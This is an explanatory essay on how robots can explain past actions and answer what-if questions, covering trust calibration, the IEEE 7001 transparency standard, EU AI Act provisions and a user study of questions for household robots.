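# Explaining Past Actions and Answering Counterfactual Questions in Human-Robot Interaction

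## The two kinds of question and their connection to trust

Human-robot interaction research studies how people and robots work and live together, including what a robot should be able to tell people about its own behaviour. Someone who shares a home, a hospital ward or a workshop with a robot may want to know why it has just done something, or what it would do in circumstances that have not come up. Researchers hope that good answers will help people trust robots, or at least trust them the right amount. This has become more pressing as robots leave the factory. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) count more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners that have been used in private homes, and name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies now developing robots for human surroundings.

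### One rule, four answers

An imaginary care robot works in an elderly woman's flat. At 8:00 in the morning, it reminds her to take her medicine. She does not respond, and at 8:10 it reminds her again. When another 15 minutes pass without a response, it calls a nurse. That evening, the woman's daughter wants to know what happened.

The daughter asks, "Why did you call the nurse?", and the robot answers that her mother had not responded to two reminders and that 15 minutes had passed since the second. This is a past-action explanation, an account of why a system did what it did in circumstances that actually occurred. She then asks, "Why did you call instead of reminding again?" This is a contrastive question, which sets the action against an alternative, called the foil. The robot answers that it had already used both of its reminders. If it adds, "Had she replied, I would not have called,"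 it has given a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the circumstances that would have changed the action. Then the daughter asks, "What would you do if she fell?" This is a what-if question, and the answer, "I would call the nurse at once," describes what the robot would do in a situation that has not occurred.

All four answers come from one rule, which researchers call a policy. A policy determines which action a robot takes in a given situation, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it. This robot's policy has five lines. The robot checks them in order from the top and acts on the first that fits its situation.

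1. If she has fallen, call the nurse.
2. If no dose is due, or she has responded, wait.
3. If she has had no reminder, or has had one and ten minutes have passed, remind her.
4. If she has had two reminders and 15 minutes have passed since the second, call the nurse.
5. Otherwise, wait.

The policy π maps a situation s to an action a, so π(s) = a. At 8:25, s consisted of five facts: no fall, a dose due, no response, two reminders, and 15 minutes since the last reminder. Line 4 was the first line to match s, so a was the call.

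| Answer | What the robot starts from | What it has to find | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-action explanation | s and a | the facts in s that led to a | two reminders, no response, 15 minutes |
| Contrastive explanation | s, a and a foil | the facts in s that led to a and not to the foil | two reminders already |
| Counterfactual explanation | s and a | a nearby situation s′ where π(s′) differs from a | the same morning, with a reply |
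| What-if answer | an s′ that the user supplies | π(s′) | call the nurse at once |

The rows require different information. To explain what it did that morning, the robot needs a record of it. To answer the question about a fall, it needs no record, but it must be able to run its policy on the hypothetical situation the daughter describes. Even an excellent log would not give it that ability. The daughter also mentions only the fall and leaves the other four facts open. This doesn't affect the answer, because line 1 overrides the rest. If she had asked "what would you do if she didn't respond?", the answer would have depended on how many reminders the robot had already given, and it would have had to ask her for that number or assume one.

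Even the plain question "why did you call the nurse?" may have an unstated foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". A daughter who stresses the word "nurse" may well mean "rather than me", in which case an answer about 15 minutes of silence misses her point. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), several studies have found that people's questions about plans are contrastive. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil to filter out whatever does not bear on the choice between the two actions. If the foil is "remind again", the robot explains that it had used up its reminders, and if it is "wait a little longer", the robot cites the 15 minutes of silence. *Contrastive Explanation*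 (2018) builds on the same idea, the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that the answer cite a difference between what happened and the foil. Giving two complete explanations, one for each action, would be longer and less relevant.

A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual because neither happened. The foil is an alternative outcome, whereas the "had she replied" clause describes an alternative cause, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes clear. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, list "What if" and "How to be that" (what would have to change for a different result) as separate user questions, but call both counterfactual. Samarasinghe (2023), in *Counterfactual learning in enhancing resilience in autonomous agent systems*, describes counterfactuals as what-if questions, but illustrates them with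 a refused loan applicant who earned $30,000 and would have got the loan on $45,000. The system chose the $45,000 figure; the applicant never asked about it. Systems normally choose such a figure by looking for the smallest change that would alter the result, which is how *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) defines this sort of counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation therefore describes the policy only in situations close to what happened, whereas a what-if question can be about any situation, and people will tend to ask about the ones they fear.

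The first answer tells the daughter little about the robot's policy. Suppose the robot's situation consisted of ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. The explanation cites three of those facts. If she reads it generously, as a promise to call whenever those three hold, it settles what the robot would do in 2⁷ = 128 situations and leaves 896 open. "Had she replied, I would not have called" rules out calling in another 128. Neither answer covers a fall at noon, when no dose is due. If line 1 were deleted from the policy, the robot would still explain the morning in the same words, and just as honestly, but its true answer to the question about a noon fall would become "I would wait".

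The answer to one fully specified what-if question covers one situation, while the explanation covers 128. The advantage of the what-if answer is that the daughter chose the situation. One could print a five-line policy for her, but a printout of a neural network's weights would be of little use to her, so she has to learn about that policy one question at a time.

### Predicting a new morning, re-running an old one

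*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) puts "if she replied" and "had she replied" on different levels of a three-level hierarchy. The lowest level is association, P(y | x), which is how likely y is given that we observe x. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x), z), which is how likely y is if somebody brings x about and we then observe z. The third is counterfactuals, P(yₓ | x′, y′), which is how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. "Will aspirin cure my headache?" belongs to the second level, and "was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" to the third. A model sufficient for answering third-level questions is also sufficient for second-level ones, but the reverse does not hold, because nobody can observe how patients who have had a drug would have done without it.

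Suppose the television in the flat is loud on one morning in ten and then drowns out anything the woman says. If she replies to the robot's reminders on some future morning, it will hear her and wait with probability 0.9, and miss her and end up calling with probability 0.1. Now suppose the log shows that the television was at full volume throughout the morning of the call. Had she replied that morning, the robot would not have heard her and would still have called. The probability of a call is therefore 1, not 0.1, and the reassuring "had she replied, I would not have called" is false of that morning, even though the robot's policy has not changed.

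*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the usual calculation as three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, impose the change, and work out the consequences with the background unchanged. For the five-line policy taken by itself, the distinction between the two kinds of question disappears. If s means what the robot registered, chance plays no part, and either question can be answered by reading off π(s′). The distinction returns when noise, hidden conditions or a chain of events come between the change and the action. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining policies learned by trial and error, repeats a past episode with every chance event fixed. This requires access to the environment's random processes, which is possible in a simulator but not in a flat. The paper also acknowledges that the same conditions are unlikely to recur, so a perfect re-run of one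 accident may be a poor guide to the next.

Some questions combine the two kinds. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), a user can ask a self-driving car "what if vehicle 1 had stopped?" about traffic it has already encountered. The user chooses what to change, and the rest of the scenario comes from what actually happened.

"Because she did not reply" can be true even when "had she replied, I would not have called" is false. Suppose the woman's silence led the robot to call the nurse at 8:25, and a smoke alarm, which also makes the robot call the nurse, went off at 8:26. Had she replied, the robot would still have called the nurse, a minute later. Counterfactual theories of causation start from roughly the idea that the first statement means the second, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001)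 reports that forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. The daughter may trust the robot very little and still leave her mother alone with it because she has to go to work. Lee and See list other factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as workload, confidence in one's own abilities, and whether there is time to switch the machine on.

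Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected potentially helpful automated controllers. Lee and See also discuss how closely trust follows the separate functions of a machine, which they call functional specificity. This matters a good deal for the care robot. A month of punctual reminders is a reason to trust it with medicines, but a person with one general feeling about "the robot" will also trust it with falls, where the reminders are almost no evidence of reliability.

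Trust, then, is something in the person. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, a property of the robot that describes how far its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance by both users and bystanders. In their view, designers should aim to maximise trustworthiness. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes undertrust and overtrust as mismatches between trust and trustworthiness, and proposes transparency as part of the remedy.

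Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording behaviour. The 2022 paper *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) warns against using one as a measure of the other. A common behavioural measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a nurse expects a visit to take 10 minutes, the robot says 20, and she revises her estimate to 15, the weight of advice is 0.5.

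*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to determine whether people were right to rely on a system's advice. Two popular measures are of limited help here: the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which person and system agree, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their minds after seeing the advice. If a nurse gets 100 alarms from a robot, 80 of them justified, and acts on every one, her agreement fraction is 100%, but she has over-relied on the robot by accepting all 20 false alarms. Ignoring justified alarms would be under-reliance.

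Two finer measures depend on what people would have decided alone, and in 20 of the 22 studies people decided once before the advice and once after it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they start out wrong and the system is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the system is wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal this kind of appropriate reliance.

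These measures suit situations where people receive advice and can later check it against a correct answer. A robot in a flat mostly acts rather than advises, so reliance on it is better judged by whether the daughter goes out for the afternoon or the nurse drops the midday visit. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest recording how accurately people anticipate a robot's movements and how often they intervene.

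A higher trust score is therefore an odd goal. If the robot lacks line 1, an honest answer about falls should make the daughter trust it less, yet that answer would count as a failure in a study that graded it by her trust rating. Visser (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observes that explainability researchers have often assumed that explanations will raise trust, and describes the evidence as mixed or inconclusive. Some of this is to be expected, because a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it.

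### Two routes from transparency to trust

Transparency means the honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form its audience can use. This definition follows Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), whose paper *IEEE P7001* describes a draft standard that places why-questions and what-if questions on separate levels of transparency for users. They write that, for users, transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence". Calibration builds confidence when a robot deserves more than it has, but lowers it when the robot deserves less. The paper lists over-confidence among its open problems.

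A robot can build trust by explaining what it did. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argue that once people have an idea of what a robot does, a surprise will probably weaken their trust if they cannot make sense of it. For example, the resident may be surprised when a nurse comes to the door because she spent half an hour in the shower. If the robot can cite its 15-minute limit, she at least knows that nothing has broken, and she can ask for a longer limit. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, give the example of a robot that drops an object. Its gripper may have slipped, or it may have acted on the false belief that a user told it to let go. These causes can look the same to an observer but need different remedies. People may also want a justification, which has to refer to a norm. The resident is asking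 for one if she understands the limit but objects that it takes no account of her privacy.

Researchers on this route disagree about what makes an explanation good. Papagni and Koeszegi judge explanations by their plausibility. They argue that perfect explanations do not exist and that an explanation succeeds when the people involved come to agree that it makes sense. Arnold and colleagues insist that an explanation represent the robot's actual operation, and regard rationalisations made up afterwards as highly problematic in a robot that shares space with people. If the aim is calibrated trust, Arnold and colleagues' position is stronger. A plausible but false story can restore trust after a fault just as well as after a sound decision, so the trust it restores carries no information about the robot. Plausibility still matters, because an accurate explanation can calibrate trust only if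 the listener believes it.

The other route makes the robot predictable. Winfield and colleagues argue that answers to questions like "what would you do if I fell down?" help a user build a mental model of how the robot behaves in different situations. The user can then rely on the robot when she expects it to cope and make other arrangements when she doesn't. She can ask such questions before the robot has done anything. Papagni and Koeszegi criticise earlier models of explanation for assuming that people ask only after an anomaly, since a newcomer has no expectations for the robot to violate. They argue that, at first contact, an account of what the robot can and cannot do may substitute for experience with it.

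Arnold and colleagues discuss a case that shows the harm a lack of either kind of answer can do. A robot patrolling a public boardwalk near Los Angeles advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed its buttons to reach the police, but the robot made no call and continued on its round. If the bystander had then asked, "Why won't you call the police?", an answer about the robot's limited role might have cleared up the confusion, but it would have come late for the person who needed the police. An answer to "What would you do if I pressed this in an emergency?" would have been more useful, but such answers depend heavily on someone thinking to ask beforehand. They also depend on the robot predicting its own behavior correctly. A robot's answer that it would call a nurse at once is no help if someone falls in a bathroom that its sensors do not reach.

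The routes also cross. As Arnold and colleagues point out, a causal account of what a robot is doing carries implicit commitments about what it will do next, so a robot that called after 15 minutes of silence today should do the same tomorrow. Conversely, a robot's promise to call after a fall gives the daughter grounds to blame its makers if her mother falls and no call goes out. People can also learn to predict a robot just by watching it. If trust rises after a why-answer, then, the listener may now find the robot predictable or may merely find the incident excusable. To tell which, an experimenter has to ask her what the robot will do in a new case, which tests what researchers call simulatability.

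## A standard that ranks the two questions: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. It ranks the daughter's two kinds of question, placing a robot's ability to answer "what would you do if...?" one level above its ability to answer "why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues described the draft, P7001, in 2021. The final version came out on 4 March 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists it as an active standard.

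The drafters wanted assessors to be able to test transparency. They cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, but complain that each set defines it differently and vaguely. IEEE 7001 instead lists properties, such as a user manual or a data recorder, that an assessor can find present or absent. A company can use the list to assess a finished product or to specify a new one. The standard covers care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and loan software. It doesn't advise on how to design transparency into any of them, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

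### Five groups and six levels

Different people need to know different things about a robot, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups. Users need to understand what the robot is doing and why. Bystanders and the general public need to know that it is a machine and what data it collects about them. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the robot, and accident investigators need a recording of what happened. Lawyers and expert witnesses need, among other things, proof that the maker assessed the ethical risks. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

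A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a decent manual could qualify. The drafters warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading.

Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the users' scale, for robots only:

| Level | What the maker has to provide | What the daughter would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual setting out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | The five-line policy in print |
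| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A screen on which she can try out a missed dose or a fall |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in text or speech | "Your mother had not responded to two reminders" |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | "I would call the nurse at once" |
| 5 | Not defined | |

Level 5 is empty only in this shortened version. In the full draft of August 2021, it is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) uses that draft and reports that the published standard made no changes relevant to its study.

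A manual also describes what the robot will do in situations that have not arisen, and a good simulation comes close to a what-if function, so the levels are not strictly ordered from past to future. Level 4 lets users describe a situation in their own words and get an immediate answer. This is much more useful for a robot whose behaviour would take a thousand pages to describe than for one with a five-line policy that users can easily read in full.

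Level 3 covers only the robot's previous action, so a maker could meet it with a function that explains just the last thing the robot did. That function couldn't answer the daughter's question in the evening about the call the robot made at 8:25 that morning, because the robot has done other things since.

The users' levels are also not cumulative, unlike those for accident investigators, where each level adds something to the robot's log. A maker may offer the simulation without the manual, or the what-if function without the why-function. A robot with only a what-if function reaches level 4, while one with a manual, a simulation and a why-function reaches level 3. Yet the owner of the level 4 robot cannot ask it why it called the nurse. Because the highest level doesn't show which lower levels a robot meets, the worked examples in the 2021 paper list every level it meets for its users,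 as in "1, 2".

### Evidence or judgement?

Winfield and colleagues rank what-if answers higher because they help a user build a mental model. They write only that such a function "might be" a higher level of explainability, and they offer no experiment or user survey to support this. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, had already written that the user of a care robot should understand what it might do in different circumstances and should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" when it surprised her, but he did not then rank one above the other.

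The levels are also ordered by difficulty. The drafters set level 1 at what one would expect of a well-designed robot in 2021 and made each later level more demanding, to push designers beyond current practice. So level 4 may sit above level 3 because it is more useful, harder to build, or both.

What-if answers may not be harder to build than explanations of past actions. If the robot's policy is a neural network, a programmer can feed it a new input and see which action it produces, but finding out which features of an old input produced an action is a research problem. The hard part of a what-if question is first turning "if she fell" into the images and sensor readings that a fall would produce. Some researchers have given robots internal simulators to help with this.

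Schor and colleagues asked designers how hard each level would be to provide. Of the 31 who rated level 3, 11 called it difficult and 11 easy. Of the 31 who rated level 4, 12 called it difficult and 8 easy. Sixteen of 32 called level 2 difficult, although the drafters had ranked it as easier than levels 3 and 4. The ratings matched the drafters' order only at the ends of the scale, with level 1 the easiest and level 5 the hardest. When asked what they were likely to provide in future, 14 of the 40 designers chose level 4 and 10 chose level 3.

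These figures do little to support a ranking by difficulty, but they are also weak evidence against it, because the sample is small and the survey's short definition of level 4 was ambiguous. It described an explanation of "the system's activity in a given situation", which a designer could easily take to mean a situation that had actually occurred.

The ranking rests on judgement, and is sensible if the goal is to help people predict a robot. But the published standard, as quoted by the AI Standards Hub, contains a different general principle, that it should "always be possible to understand why and how the system behaved" as it did. That principle is about the past, so by that measure level 3 would matter more. An experiment could settle part of the question by giving one group of users a why-function and another a what-if function, then comparing how well each group predicts what the robot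 does next.

### A hospital cleaner that answers neither question

Winfield and colleagues use an invented company, NextVac, to show how a manufacturer might apply the standard. NextVac makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new line to hospitals, clinics and elder care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then write down which transparency level the robot should reach for each group, draft a product specification and assess its ethical risks, repeating the process until the design is sound.

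For users, the company chooses levels 1 and 2, a thorough manual and an interactive online guide, and requires neither a why-function nor a what-if function. It expects that the robot will not need a complex interface, because the robot will have only a limited number of behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. The drafters recommend writing down why a higher level is not necessary, as the company does here.

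The reasoning is sound for a machine whose whole policy fits in a manual, but having few behaviours does not guarantee that it will fit. The care robot has only three (wait, remind and call), yet the daughter still has many questions about which situations lead to which behaviour. Hospital staff could have the same problem. A nurse who finds the cleaning robot parked across a doorway can see from its lights that it has stopped, but may not be able to see whether it has detected a patient, lost its map or run out of power. She may not have read the manual either, since it is for operators and facilities managers. The robot's log might not help anyone explain the incident later, because the company requires a record of the robot's high-level decisions but not the next level up, which would add the reasons for them.

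### The drafters' own worries

Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people too confident in a model, and they suggest that such tools may add to automation bias, the tendency to place unwarranted trust in automated systems. The users' scale does not protect against this, because an assessor checks that a why-function exists and gives honest information but does not measure how it affects anyone's trust. A maker could therefore move a robot up the scale while its users' trust became less well calibrated.

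The working group also debated whether a plain log was enough or whether the robot should put the information in context, since any context the system supplies is its own interpretation and may introduce errors or bias. For example, the care robot's log records that it registered no response by 8:25, but the robot answered, "Your mother had not responded," which is false if she answered and the television drowned her out.

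Explanations can also reveal too much. The drafters' other fictional product is a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, and some of its explanations might disclose personal information about the child who owns it.

Finally, the drafters admit that levels 3 and 4 called for techniques that nobody had yet developed enough for designers to apply readily. This is hard to reconcile with the draft standard, which, as Schor and colleagues quote it, describes all the levels as "judged to be technically feasible". Perhaps the drafters meant feasible in principle, but that does little to help companies build products that meet those levels.

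### What designers made of it

Schor and colleagues ran their study between September and December 2021, just before IEEE approved the standard. They then interviewed 22 of the 40 survey respondents, who were engineers, product managers, interface designers and entrepreneurs, most of them working in France. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for one of two cases from the standard's appendices, either a video site that moderates content or a lender that scores loan applicants. The standard recommends all three levels for both cases. Only four interviewees found their level appropriate, while eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven did not find it appropriate.

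Over half of them thought that the levels gave too little information to act on. A software engineer with 30 years' experience concluded that he could not say whether a system met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they needed. If experienced engineers cannot apply the yes-or-no test, the levels are less testable than the drafters hoped.

The most relevant objections are to level 3. One interviewee thought that an explanation after a moderation decision would often just frustrate people, who could have made a different video if they had known beforehand what the system was looking for. Another saw no point in explaining how a company uses personal data once the user has handed it over. Both wanted the information earlier, which fits the drafters' preference for answers about the future. But these designers were guessing at what users want, neither case involved a robot, and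 the interviews did not cover level 4.

The standard may have trouble reaching the people who build such systems. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, and ten did not seem to know what an official standard was.

### The standard in 2026

The American National Standards Institute's catalogue entry for IEEE 7001, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, lists no amendments or corrections. The drafters had proposed judging the standard's success by its use on real robots and AI systems, and by offshoot standards for particular fields such as driverless cars or healthcare. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, so no offshoot is in development there. There is also little evidence of use. The standard has an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of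 Autonomous Systems*, but this does not show that anybody has built a robot to it.

European law gives makers little reason to start using IEEE 7001. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one such standard for high-risk systems so far, which covers quality management. European standards bodies have adopted a different standard on transparency, which iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes as a taxonomy, or common vocabulary, for the information organisations provide about their AI systems.

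### The AI Act's two directions

The *EU AI Act* also has backward-looking and forward-looking provisions. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use, which an organisation can read before the system has done anything. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation also needs those instructions to explain a decision later.

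In IEEE's terms, Article 13 resembles level 1, and Article 86 resembles a slow version of level 3 in which the organisation answers instead of the machine. Nothing in either article corresponds to level 4. Article 86 probably wouldn't help the daughter, because a robot's call to a nurse over a missed dose is not clearly the kind of decision it covers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the Act's dates of application in July 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear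 whether anyone can use the right before then.

Many robots will instead fall under the EU's machinery law. The amendment takes machinery out of the Act's main regime and instructs the European Commission to add matching requirements, including those on transparency, to the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

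## What people want to ask a household robot

Winfield and colleagues ranked what-if answers above explanations of past actions without surveying users. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people wanted to ask household robots, and had each person rate the importance of their own questions. What-if questions were rare, but they belonged to the category with the highest ratings. Why-questions were more than twice as common, and their category was rated second to last. These results are weaker evidence for the IEEE ranking than they appear to be.

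### Collecting the questions

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant watched four or five videos and read two texts, chosen at random from 15 videos and 7 texts. The videos averaged 35 seconds and came from public demonstrations by companies and laboratories such as Google, Figure and 1X. They showed robots making a bed, folding a T-shirt, cooking shrimp or feeding a cat. In some videos, a person was steering the robot remotely. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included failures, such as a broken plate.

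For one prompt, participants had to write two questions about the behaviour in the scenario that would require the robot to "explain itself and its behavior". For another, they had to write two more that such a robot should be able to answer about its task and behaviour in general. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question. The researchers discarded 144 of the 2,037 questions they received, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?"

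Lennart Wachowiak sorted the rest without a ready-made scheme, by giving the questions descriptive labels and then merging related labels into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person labelled a sample of 96 questions, eight from each category, and chose the same category for 79% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 8% agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements had no right answer because the question was ambiguous. "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be a question about the robot's abilities or about how many forks are left.

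| Category | Share of questions | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
| Assessment of the task or itself | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | "Are there any foods that have expired?" |
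| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How did you know | 6.4% | "How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
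| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Of the 190 why-questions, 28% named an alternative to what the robot had done. In 33 questions the alternative was a different course of action, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", and in 21 it was an extra task the robot had left undone. For the remaining why-questions, the robot would have to work out the alternative itself. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot asked why it chose the orange could look at which other fruits were on the table.

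The categories also indicate what a robot needs to answer each question. A log is enough for the question about the washing machine. The robot may have to go and look to find out whether any food has expired. To answer whether it can wash the dishes too, it needs a list of its abilities or a model that predicts what it can do. The question about the dropped piece of clothing requires a way to run the robot's policy on an imagined situation. A language model can answer any of these questions fluently without the necessary information, but it may make the answer up.

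How often people asked each kind of question depended heavily on whether they had watched a video or read a text. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about texts but only 16% of those about videos, because people who have watched a robot fold a T-shirt don't need to ask what it did. A daughter who arrives hours after the robot called a nurse is more like the people who read texts, since she didn't see what happened. The shares in the table therefore reflect this mixture of videos and texts, and would be different for a robot that always worked while its owner was out.

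### Rare questions with high ratings

A plain average of the ratings could mislead. If generous raters happened to ask most of the what-if questions, that category would score well for the wrong reason. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = category mean + participant's baseline + scenario's baseline + residual

The participant's baseline accounts for a person's general tendency to rate high or low, and the scenario's baseline accounts for the tendency of a video or text to receive high or low ratings. The model then estimates the score each category would get from an average participant in an average scenario.

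Questions about potential issues scored highest, with an estimated mean of 4.01 (95% confidence interval 3.82 to 4.20). Why-questions scored 3.58 (3.42 to 3.75), and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. The gap of 0.43 between potential issues and why-questions is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007 after correction for multiple comparisons), but it is not large. Participants' baselines had a standard deviation of 0.58, so ratings depended at least as much on the participant as on the kind of question. No category scored below 3.5, so people did not regard why-questions as unimportant.

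The highly rated categories have more to do with mistakes than with the future. Questions about abilities are about what the robot could do next, yet they scored only about 3.64, barely above why-questions. "How did you know" questions are mostly about the basis for something the robot has done or routinely does, and they scored about 3.95, almost as high as potential issues. People want to know whether the robot can tell clean dishes from dirty ones, whether the chicken is safe to eat and what happens if something goes wrong. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise identify safety, failure and potential issues as the common theme.

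The score of 4.01 also covers more than what-if questions. Of the 118 questions about potential issues, 77 were what-if questions, 37 asked how the robot makes sure it does things correctly, such as "How do you detect and correct mistakes during folding?", and 4 asked whether a particular problem ever occurs. The paper gives no separate mean for the 77. If we treat the model's estimates as ordinary averages, the other 41 questions would have to average about 4.8 out of 5 for the what-if questions to average 3.58, the same as the why-questions. That is unlikely, so what-if questions probably do rate higher than why-questions. But if the other 41 averaged 4.5, the what-if questions would average about 3.75, which is below "how did you know". The researchers have published every rating, so the what-if questions' actual mean can be calculated.

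A more serious problem is that the what-if subcategory is limited by definition to challenges, errors and changes in external circumstances, while the why category has no such limit. Only 26 of the 190 why questions asked about a failure or inability, such as "Why did you bump into the bed?", and many of the rest were like the one about the eggs. The comparison is therefore partly between questions about things going wrong and questions about routine housework. A fairer test would have people rate "Why did you bump into the bed?" against "What would you do if you bumped into the bed?"

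### What a rating can tell us

Participants rated only the questions they had come up with themselves, so designers can't tell from the study how much people would value answers to questions they hadn't thought of. Someone who asks what a robot would do if it dropped a hot pan probably worries about hot pans. The model corrects for people who rate everything highly, but it can't correct for this, because people who never thought of the question didn't rate it. Participants also had to write about 20 questions each, and "why did you do that?" is an easy one to add when ideas run out. If all 100 people had rated the same list, the order might have been different.

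The ratings also come from people who watched a robot on a screen for half a minute. Wachowiak and colleagues expect questions to change over time, with newcomers asking what the robot can do and long-term owners asking why it has deviated from its normal behaviour. If so, why-questions may become more important the longer a household has a robot. None of the videos focused on a robot making an error or breaking a social norm, which is when people have the most obvious reason to ask why.

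The study also did not measure trust. Participants rated how much they wanted a robot to be able to answer questions, but they never received any answers. The only related result is that people with more positive attitudes towards robots gave higher ratings (correlations of about 0.3). This does not fit well with the idea that wary people most want answers, as a way of building trust. The researchers suggest that enthusiasts may simply expect more of robots.

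### Novices and experienced users

Participants rated their experience with robots from 1 to 7. The 76 people who chose 1 to 3 devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the environment, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 people who chose 4 or higher. The more experienced group asked a larger share of their questions about potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points), how the robot makes decisions (3.5 points) and the robot's abilities (2.9 points).

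People who already knew something about robots were the most likely to ask what a robot would do in a difficult situation. Most users of a care robot will be novices, so a designer might do better to have the robot offer a few what-if answers on its first day than to wait for users to ask. The evidence is weak, however, because twenty-four people is a small group, only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, and the paper reports no significance tests for these differences. The study also compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that novices start asking about potential issues as they gain experience.

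### Asking why in order to predict

One participant asked why the robot had put the tools where it did, "so next time I can find them". This is coded as a why-question, but she wanted to predict where the robot would put the tools. An answer that mentioned only that day's circumstances ("the top drawer was open") would be true but would not help her. She needs the rule, for example that the robot puts tools in the nearest drawer with space. The ratings cannot show how many of the other why-questions had the same purpose, because nobody asked the participants why they wanted the answers.

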